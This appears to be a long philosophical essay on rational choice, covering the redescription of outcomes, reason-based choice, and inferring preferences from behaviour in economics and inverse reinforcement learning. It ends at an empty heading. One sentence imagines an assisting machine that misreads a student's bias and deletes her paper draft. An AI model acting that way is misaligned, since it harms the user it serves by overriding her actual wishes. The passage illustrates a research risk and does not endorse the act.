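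Dietrich and List (2016) prove a subtler version of the same result in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. Suppose a woman takes an apple when offered an apple, a banana or a coconut, but takes the banana when there is no coconut. No ranking of the three fruits fits both choices. But if "an apple when there is a coconut" and "an apple when there is no coconut" count as different options, and likewise for the banana, then each option occurs on only one menu. Her choices therefore can't conflict, and some ranking will fit whatever she does.

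Dietrich and List conclude that we can test whether she has a ranking only if we also assume something about what her options are. They compare this with what Urbain Le Verrier did when Mercury strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. He kept the theory and assumed that there was another planet, Vulcan. Scientists often have to make such assumptions, but they can be false, as Le Verrier's was.

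### Maurice stays at home

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked how far redescription can go. His example, which Mamou (2018) discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone climbing, whereas nobody thinks it cowardly to turn down Rome. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

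1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

There is no cycle in this list, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent it.

Maurice's explanation is reasonable enough, but anyone with cyclic preferences could come up with one. If there are no ties, three choices between pairs of destinations can go eight ways. Six of these fit a ranking of the destinations, and the other two are cycles, which transitivity rules out. If each destination counts as a different outcome depending on the alternative, transitivity rules out none of the eight. It still requires Maurice to prefer the first outcome on his list to the third, but nobody can offer him that choice, because once he can go mountaineering, staying at home means turning it down. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

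Broome suggested two solutions. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people draw any distinctions they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Under either solution, Maurice's preferences break the rules if it is irrational for him to mind looking like a coward, but not otherwise.

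Both solutions need a view about which differences it is rational to care about, and the axioms don't provide one. This is awkward for decision theorists who follow Hume, who held that no preference is contrary to reason in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another. Broome argues that this requirement rules out no pattern of actual choices unless they also say which differences may matter, and that they would then no longer be Humeans.

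### Regret in the Allais gambles

Redescribing the outcomes can also reconcile the Allais preferences with expected utility. People with these preferences choose a certain $24,000 over a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but a 33% chance of $27,000 over a 34% chance of $24,000. The proof that no utility function fits both choices treats winning nothing as the same outcome in every gamble. But a woman who turns down a certain $24,000 and wins nothing may regret it for years, whereas in the second pair of gambles she would probably have won nothing anyway. If winning nothing with regret is worse for her than simply winning nothing, both of her choices can maximise expected utility.

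To see how much regret this takes, let nothing have a utility of 0 and $24,000 a utility of 1, and suppose that $27,000 is worth 1.05 to her. In the second pair, the gamble on the larger prize has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.05 = 0.3465, which is more than 0.34. In the first pair, she should take the certain money if

1 > (33/34) × 1.05 + (1/34) × *r*

where *r* is the utility of winning nothing with regret. This is true if *r* is below −0.65, so the regret has to be about two thirds as bad as winning $24,000 is good. For someone who values every dollar equally, it would have to be as bad as losing more than $75,000.

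Peace of mind would also explain the choices. If a certain $24,000 comes with a feeling of security worth a little over $2,200, the person who values every dollar equally will make the same two choices. The dollar value of the security can be much smaller than that of the regret, because she is sure to feel secure but has only one chance in 34 of feeling regret. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

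If Ann wanted to avoid regret, she wasn't wasting her money when she paid a dollar to have somebody bind her to the riskier gamble. Once bound, she would never have to turn down a certain $24,000, so she would have less to regret if she lost.

But neither explanation has to be true. Another woman might make the same choices because she dislikes risk itself, while expecting not to regret a loss. We could still add regret to the description of her outcomes to make the formula fit her choices, but we would be describing feelings she doesn't have.

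An experiment could help separate these cases. In the second pair, the woman would draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 1 to 34 win $24,000 in the safer gamble, and tickets 1 to 33 win $27,000 in the riskier one. If she takes the riskier gamble and draws ticket 34, she will know that her choice cost her $24,000, much as it would have in the first pair. If such regret explains her choices, she should switch to the safer gamble when she learns that she will see her ticket. If she doesn't switch, that would be evidence against the regret explanation.

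### The second-largest slice

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that economists can't avoid this problem by treating a preference as just a pattern of choice and looking for consistency in the choices themselves. His reason is that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

One seemingly harmless condition is that if you pick something from a large menu, you should still pick it after someone removes options you didn't want. By the same logic, if the world champion in some game is from Pakistan, that player must also be the champion of Pakistan. But suppose a dinner guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered three slices of different sizes, she takes the middle one. If the host removes the largest, the middle slice becomes the largest, so she takes the smallest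 instead. This violates the condition, but most people would call her polite rather than irrational.

Suppose her sister makes exactly the same choices but wants as much cake as she can get. The sister is making a mistake every time. Nobody could use a list of the slices they took to tell them apart.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* mentions other reasons why the menu can matter. Someone might value the freedom to reject an option. A man who eats nothing is fasting if there is food on the table, but merely going hungry if there isn't. The menu can also be informative. A visitor might prefer staying for a cup of tea with a friend to going home, but leave in a hurry if the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The expected utility rule can handle this case without new outcomes, because the offer changes what the visitor believes about the friend, and the rule already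 accounts for beliefs through the probabilities.

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that Sen's examples seem inconsistent only because they leave out features crucial to the choice. The polite guest always takes the second-largest slice, so her choices are consistent if we describe the slices by their rank in size. The description needs only the facts she uses to apply her rule, not the judgement that taking the largest slice is rude. Redescribing the slices doesn't refute Sen's main claim, however, because we have to know her rule before we can know that a slice's rank matters and the number of cherries on it doesn't.

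### Putting reasons into the theory

Dietrich and List try to make this missing information part of the theory. They treat each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which motivate the person in a given situation. The person ranks bundles the same way in every situation and picks the option whose motivating properties rank highest.

In one of their examples, Pauline and William are choosing fruit at a dinner party. Both like big fruit but think it is impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. But William forgets his manners when he smells chocolate.

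| Fruit in the basket | Pauline takes | William takes |
|---|---|---|
| Two small apples, one big banana | an apple | an apple |
| Two small apples, two big bananas | a banana | a banana |
| Two small apples, one big banana, one small chocolate-covered pear | an apple | the banana |

Pauline always cares about size and politeness, but whether it is polite to take a banana depends on how many there are. The smell of chocolate changes which properties William cares about. Dietrich and List suggest that people who follow social norms are often like Pauline, while people swayed by how options are presented are often like William. Both would be irrational under a theory that ranks only kinds and sizes of fruit, but rational under one that treats every fruit in every basket as a separate option.

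*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) shows that a single ranking of bundles of properties can explain how a person's preferences change if and only if the preferences meet two conditions. First, the person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property starts to matter, it doesn't change the person's preference between two options that both lack it.

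Someone can meet these conditions and still weigh reasons in a circle. Suppose a car buyer can choose a Hummer, which is fast and big, a Beetle, which is fast and environmentally friendly, or a hybrid, which is big and environmentally friendly. Thinking only about speed and size, the buyer prefers the Beetle to the hybrid, so speed outweighs size. Thinking only about size and the environment, the buyer prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so size outweighs the environment. Thinking only about speed and the environment, the buyer prefers the hybrid to the Hummer, so the environment outweighs speed. The buyer's ranking of the three cars is transitive in each state of mind, although the reasons behind these rankings don't form a consistent ranking themselves. The circle couldn't arise if there were also cars with only one of these features and the buyer ranked all the cars transitively with all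 three features in mind.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the theory explains what a reason is. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. Schwarz asks why we shouldn't say that the colour of the cup motivates you, since that would predict the same choice. If we answer that colour isn't your reason, we are using the idea of a reason to apply the theory. Schwarz also points out that we can account for politeness by describing outcomes in more detail, without letting the relevant properties vary between situations.

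Dietrich and List recognise that their theory, too, could explain any behaviour if it allowed properties such as "being this apple in this basket", so they exclude far-fetched properties on psychological grounds. Shoppers, for example, don't care whether a yoghurt's label has an even number of letters. They don't claim that choices alone can settle which properties matter, and to decide between the remaining explanations they suggest asking people, measuring their brains' responses, and preferring simpler accounts. They therefore limit outcomes to differences that people plausibly do care about, whereas Broome wanted to limit them to differences that it is rational to care about.

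### Letting people draw their own distinctions

Defenders of the formula can answer Broome in a similar way, by letting Maurice decide what matters to him and then requiring his preferences to be consistent with that. James Dreier proposed a version of this in 1996. On his view, Maurice is rational if he really cares about the relation between staying at home and the climb he turned down, but irrational if he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences went in a circle. Dreier's test is whether Maurice, if such a choice were possible, would rather stay at home when he could have gone to Rome than go mountaineering.

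Mamou objects that this test can check the wrong distinction. Mauricette has the same apparent cycle as Maurice, but hers arises because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She needs to count Rome as two outcomes, so her answer about two ways of staying at home is irrelevant. The test would have to cover every distinction she might draw.

Mamou's own defence is that decision theory begins only once we have a description of the problem, which we assume includes everything the person cares about. Maurice can't claim that the three-outcome and four-outcome descriptions are both complete. He is irrational if the first is complete, but consistent if the second is. Deciding between them requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop. This defence shows that the axioms aren't contradictory or pointless, but it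 means we can't determine from the axioms alone whether Maurice is rational.

Once we fix how outcomes are described, the axioms do rule out some choices. Suppose Maurice is planning to stay at home, and a travel agent offers him a climbing trip for a small fee. He pays, because refusing would look cowardly. The agent then offers to swap the climb for Rome, and he pays again. Finally, the agent offers to cancel Rome for another fee. By Maurice's own account he should refuse, since he would now be staying at home after passing up a climb, which is the outcome he likes least. If he pays, a fear of looking like a coward can't be the whole explanation. He could draw another distinction between the outcomes, but it would also limit what he can consistently choose in other situations, just as someone who only minds looking like a coward should be happy to stay at home if nobody will ever hear about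 the climb.

The missing facts here are about what a person cares about, which is psychology in the ordinary sense. This supports the access claim. Philip Pettit similarly argued in 1991 that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of people to identify which outcomes are the same. Experiments like the one with numbered tickets could settle these facts, at least roughly, provided the experimenter fixes the description of the outcomes before seeing the choices.

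Psychology can't settle whether people are right to care about the things they care about. Suppose a man wants the labels on his yoghurt to have an even number of letters. He pays extra for it, still wants it after thinking it over, and has no further reason. Psychologists would have to count this among his motives, and his choices may satisfy every axiom. To call him irrational, we would need a view about what is worth caring about, which belongs to ethics in a broad sense. Dietrich and List's mathematics works both with the reasons that motivate people and with the reasons that should. They note that the danger of reckless driving is a reason to stop even for a driver who isn't moved by it, and one can use such reasons in the theory to work out what people ought to prefer.

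Humeans can reply that the man with the yoghurt is odd but not irrational. They could borrow a distinction from Broome's later work, which *Publications to 5 July 2023* (Broome 2023) summarises. Broome argues that whether people are rational depends only on their minds, but whether they do what they ought to do also depends on other things. A Humean could then say that the man cares about something that doesn't matter, which is a different failing from irrationality. To refute this, a critic would need an example of someone well informed, sincere and consistent who is clearly irrational because of what they care about. The critic would also need a principle that condemns this person without condemning every unusual taste.

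Even if the critic succeeded, the criterion claim wouldn't follow. A rule against caring about the number of letters on a label would make the definition of rationality longer, but it could apply to Martians as well as to humans. The definition would depend on human nature only if what it is rational to care about varied between kinds of mind.

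## Whether preferences can be read off behaviour

Even if everyone agrees on how to describe a person's outcomes in full detail, the expected utility rule still needs the person's utilities. The obvious way to find them is to watch what the person chooses. Economists call this approach revealed preference, a term from Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same price, she reveals that she prefers tea. If enough such choices gave her whole ranking, nobody would need a model of her mind to find it, and the access claim would be false.

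*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences in this way from sequences of choices: dynamic discrete choice, in economics, and inverse reinforcement learning, which computer scientists use to give machines goals by showing them what people do. Both have had practical successes. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data couldn't show what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off. Other researchers used 110 million trips in Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

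Both fields assume that people choose well by their own standards. A driver who takes the slow road may like the view or may have misread the map.

### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn from a person's behaviour without knowing how rational that person is. A policy, π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the person's utility is the total reward over time. A planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including every bias and limit. An explanation of the person's behaviour is a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy, so that p(R) = π.

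The observer sees only the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data on behaviour can't help.

Suppose a student's policy is to spend the evening watching films when her exam is next week and studying when it is tomorrow. She may want a good mark and be putting off work that she would be wiser to start earlier, or she may care more about the films than about a few extra marks and be doing exactly what suits her.

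Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. A reward function for the student consists of four numbers, one for each action in each situation, and any four numbers are compatible with what she does.

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function has no safe way to act. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown that, whatever such an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

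Three explanations of the student's policy are especially easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Rewards, exam next week | Rewards, exam tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the rewards | study 0, films 0 | study 0, films 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | study 0, films 1 | study 1, films 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | study 0, films −1 | study −1, films 0 |

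With the indifferent planner, the student wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. With the greedy planner, she wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake, which is the trivial utility function again. With the anti-greedy planner, she always does what she hates most.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who chooses the explanation with the shortest description still can't rule out the degenerate ones. This differs from curve fitting, where infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points but scientists usually do well by choosing a simple one.

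Suppose the student's full policy, covering everything she would ever do, takes a million binary digits to describe. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than that, because anyone who has the planner and the reward function can get the policy by running one on the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. But anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate explanation with another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". If K is description length, and *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two instructions, then

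K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(policy) + *b* ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + *a* + *b*

The degenerate explanations are therefore always among the shortest, give or take a few instructions.

A reward function and its negation are also about equally simple. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. When −p is given −R, the two reversals cancel, so it produces the same policy as p with R. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the student wants a good mark and tends to put things off. Her behaviour fits equally well with the explanation that she wants a bad mark, has the same tendency, and always pursues the opposite of what she wants.

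Two minus signs add a few digits to an explanation, so an observer who treats an explanation as half as likely for every extra digit would favour the one without them. But we can't tell from the argument whether that explanation has the right goal. Because both explanations predict the same behaviour, further observation would never shift the odds.

One could also penalise explanations that are slow to run. The greedy explanation looks slow, since it must consult the policy once for each available action, but the indifferent planner takes no longer than the policy. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function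 in any proportion.

### What remains a conjecture

These results depend on the programming language. In a language that encodes the sensible explanation as a single 0, that explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs apply to any language in which short programs can perform operations such as reversing a sign, as they can in ordinary languages. But nobody has a general account of what makes a language reasonable, and the choice of AIXI's reference machine had the same problem.

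Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation, which matches human judgements about when people are irrational, is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Their case is informal. One of their examples is a study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to include this bias, which psychologists call anchoring, and specify how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

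So far, this shows only that human behaviour is complicated, which makes the policy long too. But the policy also leaves out how much the person values things. Suppose a man would pay $4 for a box of chocolates after thinking of a low number and $9 after thinking of a high one. His policy includes both facts, but not what the chocolates are really worth to him. That could be $4, $9, something in between or no definite amount, and anyone explaining his behaviour has to choose one of these.

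The conjecture is true if there are many such choices and no short principle settles them. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about what is rational. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found disagreement about the Allais gambles, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple procedure for thousands of years and haven't found one. This is suggestive, but people can also disagree because they apply a short principle badly.

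The main result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is about as short as the degenerate ones, and simplicity still gives no clear reason to choose it over them.

### Noisy rationality

In practice, researchers assume a planner. The most common choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. The probability of an action *a* is proportional to

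exp(β × Q(*a*))

where Q(*a*) is the value of taking *a* now and acting well afterwards, and β measures how reliable the person is. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and as β grows, the person's choices approach perfect rationality.

Suppose that when the exam is a week away, the student watches films on nine evenings out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If β is 1, an evening of films is worth 2.2 more to her than an evening of study. An observer can work this out because she sometimes studies. A perfectly rational student would watch films every evening whether they were worth slightly more to her or a great deal more, so her choices would show which she preferred but not by how much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent experts from its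 theory for this reason. It also notes that assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred values. An observer who assumes a β of 2 will think the films are worth 1.1 more, and will halve every other difference as well.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. They assume that the student always does what is best for her, and that on one evening in ten something they can't see, such as a dull choice of films, makes studying more attractive. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrive at the same probabilities. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether the evening of study was a slip or the right choice.

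Neither interpretation allows for a mistake that someone makes regularly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but an observer who allows only for random slips can't correct for this. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. An observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate pleasures may infer that the student enjoys writing all night. A machine built to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

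### Experiments with the wrong model

It is hard to measure how much error a wrong model causes, because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. Asking them doesn't solve this, since biases may affect their answers too. Most researchers therefore simulate people and choose the goals and biases themselves.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of walker on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some walkers were short-sighted, some were overconfident about where a step would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the twelve kinds also acted with some randomness. The researchers used a neural network to infer the rewards from the walkers' behaviour, planned the best route for the inferred rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward that route earned.

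| What the network started from | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The walkers are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The walkers are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The walkers are close to rational, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| 7,000 examples in which the rewards are known | 89.5% |
| No assumption about how rational the walkers are | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without an assumption about rationality, the network learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted, but it predicted their moves better. On new grids, it predicted 72.4% of the perfectly rational walker's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started by assuming near-rationality. Predicting someone's behaviour well is therefore weak evidence that we know their goals.

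In 2019 the researchers judged it impractical to train a network on tasks with known rewards, because the network planned poorly. After watching the perfectly rational walker, they could earn 98.1% of the possible reward with an exact planner, but only 86.9% with the network. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) returned to the idea and proposed learning to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, though someone still has to specify the rewards in the training tasks.

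Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. They also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, if the observer knows about the bias. In one simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, which gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the reward function. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one who used the noisy model.

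A nearly correct model of human behaviour can still lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They showed that when the possible actions form a continuous range, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts but have very different goals from the ones the observer infers. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's oddities have to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to see. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the average error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition is roughly that once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action more attractive again.

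Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed their model from near-perfect play to an imitation of the real players, their estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. This is encouraging, but they had only one number to infer and already knew that the players were trying to land on the pad.

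### How small an error can matter

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a model are harmless. They proved that none are if the model assumes perfect rationality. If it assumes noisy rationality and the observer wants to know how the person would rank every policy, only an error in β is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for β in more detail. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best, the noisy model can be wrong in many more ways, as long as the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best ones most often.

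None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, which is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in the factor, however small, can make the inferred preferences far from correct. In their first paper, they had presumed that a nearly correct factor would give nearly correct preferences.

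Suppose a room gives a person 90 points on entering and takes away 100 on leaving one step later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 on entry, so the visit breaks even and the room doesn't affect what the person does. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 therefore can't tell whether the person's reward function includes such a room, or even one with amounts a million times larger. But if the factor is really 0.91, the later loss counts as 91 and the visit has a net loss of one point, or a million points in the larger version. So the observer may infer a reward function that, combined with the true factor, would make avoiding the room matter more than anything else.

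Few observers would take such a room seriously, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding reward functions of this kind might avoid the problem. But excluding them adds an assumption about what people want, and the person's true reward function has to satisfy it.

Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling all of a person's rewards does not change what the person should do, but it counts as a large error if the rewards are large. Reversing the signs of very small rewards counts as a small error, although it reverses the person's whole ranking. Skalse and Abate's own measure ignores the size of the rewards, so if someone is nearly indifferent about everything, getting all of the person's slight preferences backwards counts as the largest possible error.

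Other researchers have studied specific ways real people differ from the noisy model. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who can't properly judge the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, and in the worst cases it infers the opposite of what the person wants. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates people with limited attention who have to reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars. The researchers fitted this behaviour with a standard method that assumes unlimited attention by letting the method add a bonus for crossing patches of ice, which treats overlooking ice as liking it.

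Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which kind of film the viewer likes best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the viewer likes each of the others. If the viewer's choices instead settle into the noisy pattern, the observer can also learn how much the viewer likes the other kinds.

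Noisy rationality is also the standard assumption when companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β for comparisons where a bias is likely to distort people's judgement, so that those choices count as weaker evidence of what they want. This requires knowing where biases are likely, which the choices alone don't reveal.

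### How people read one another

People seem to infer each other's preferences from behaviour without theorems or simulations. A friend who watched the student for a week would probably guess that she wants to pass and is putting off the work, and her other friends would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree on such judgements. Their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

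People might learn how goals relate to behaviour from their own case, as the network did from examples with known rewards, if they assume that they know their own goals and that other people resemble them. The first assumption can fail, as it did for the men who explained why they preferred a face they had actually rejected.

Some normative assumptions contain hardly any psychology. For example, the assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want could apply equally to non-human agents. It rules out the explanation that a student wants a bad mark and always pursues the opposite of what she wants. It doesn't rule out the greedy explanation, in which she does exactly what she wants at every moment. To rule that out, we need to limit what she might care about. Shah and colleagues did this in their experiment by letting rewards depend on which square a walker was in,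 but not on which move the walker made.

We need more psychology to decide whether the student is procrastinating or just loves films. Her friends would consider how she complains on the last evening, what she says she will do next time, and how often people put off unpleasant work. To count her complaints as evidence of a mistake, they have to assume that she sees her interests more clearly then than she did a week before. This assumption about human beings isn't always true.

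Knowing how a person's mind works would also help us infer her preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have unless he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If we examined the procedure in her head and found that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to establish that the quantity it calculated was her chance of winning.

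Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few minimal assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest. In that case, most of what an observer needs would be ordinary psychology, such as how much an irrelevant number changes a bid for chocolates or how far ahead a driver plans. The normative part might be as short as a rule that people's complaints count for more than their habits. Nobody has yet shown that such a short list of assumptions would give answers that people's friends would accept.

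## Whether departures from the formula are mistakes

An observer who can't tell whether a choice was a mistake could ask the person who made it. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais showed Leonard Savage two pairs of gambles over lunch, and Savage made choices that his own axioms rule out. Savage later thought the problem through, reversed one of the choices, and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable and the axioms were wrong.

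Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have tried to find out whether most people, after thinking about it, agree with Savage or with Allais. If most agree with Savage, they are violating a standard they accept, and anyone modelling their preferences could reasonably correct for that. If most agree with Allais, the same corrections would erase something they care about. A majority for Savage would show that the violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but it wouldn't prove that his axioms are right, since most people may reason badly, as Stich argued against Cohen.

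### Arguments for and against Savage

Under Savage's version of independence, the sure-thing principle, people should ignore any state of the world in which their options have the same result. Without the tickets that win nothing either way, the second pair of Allais gambles offers the same choice as the first, between a certain prize and a slightly risky larger one. Allais replied that certainty has a value of its own, and that neither gamble in the second pair offers it.

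In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people a written defence of each position and then interviewed them. They moved towards the axioms during the interviews, but MacCrimmon may have talked them into it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore dropped the interview in 1974. They asked 29 people to choose between imaginary gambles. Those who obeyed the axiom read an argument for Allais's position, and those who violated it read one for Savage's. Everyone then chose again, and 17 of the 29 made the choice Allais had defended.

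Slovic and Tversky also had 39 other people read and rate both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but most of their choices followed Savage's axiom. So people's choices seemed to depend on whether they read the arguments first, which is hard to explain if they already had a settled view.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. Sixty violated the axiom before reading the arguments and 61 did afterward, but many people had switched. Thirty-two of the original violators now obeyed the axiom, and 33 of the 87 people who had obeyed it now violated it. Thirty-one people moved from obeying the axiom to the pattern Allais defended, and 16 moved the other way.

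Some people had violated the axiom in the opposite direction, taking the gamble in the first pair and the safer option in the second. Sixteen of them switched to obeying the axiom, and only two people switched from obeying it to this pattern. No well-known argument supports the pattern, and the researchers didn't offer one. People may be more willing to call a violation a mistake when they can't think of a reason for it.

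### Adopting a rule before seeing the gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the axioms before showing them any gambles in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each of six axioms as a picture in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. Transitivity, for example, became the rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets A rather than C. If participants adopted a rule, the experimenters might later use it to pick a gamble for them and pay them the result; otherwise, participants would make that choice themselves. The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as giving C to someone who chose A over B and B over C, to detect people who would agree to anything.

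Participants adopted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10%. They then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. They violated axioms they had adopted in 30% of cases and axioms they hadn't adopted in 24%, so wanting to follow an axiom didn't help them follow it. Finally, the experimenters showed each participant every conflict between their choices and the axioms they had adopted. Participants could change their choices, drop the axiom or leave the conflict unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which tested only the independence axiom.

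| Rule that participants adopted and then violated | Changed their gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| The opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, participants mostly changed their gambles but still violated the rule.)

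Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, because people who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their gambles usually kept the axiom and changed the gambles. This is reasonable for the six axioms together, but not for independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais disagreed about. Among online participants, those who had adopted the opposite of independence changed their gambles to fit it as often as those who had adopted independence itself. It is hard to see why anyone would want to follow the opposite rule, so many of these people were probably just making their answers match.

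The online participants also answered ten puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick, wrong answer. If changing one's gambles to fit the independence axiom takes insight, people who are good at such puzzles should do it more often. But among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their gambles and 17% dropped the axiom, while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Those who changed their gambles made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. One participant reported switching back to the axiom on the gambles that had "troubled me most to choose". That person may have been using the axiom to settle a difficult choice rather than discovering an error in an easy one.

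### Which violations people correct

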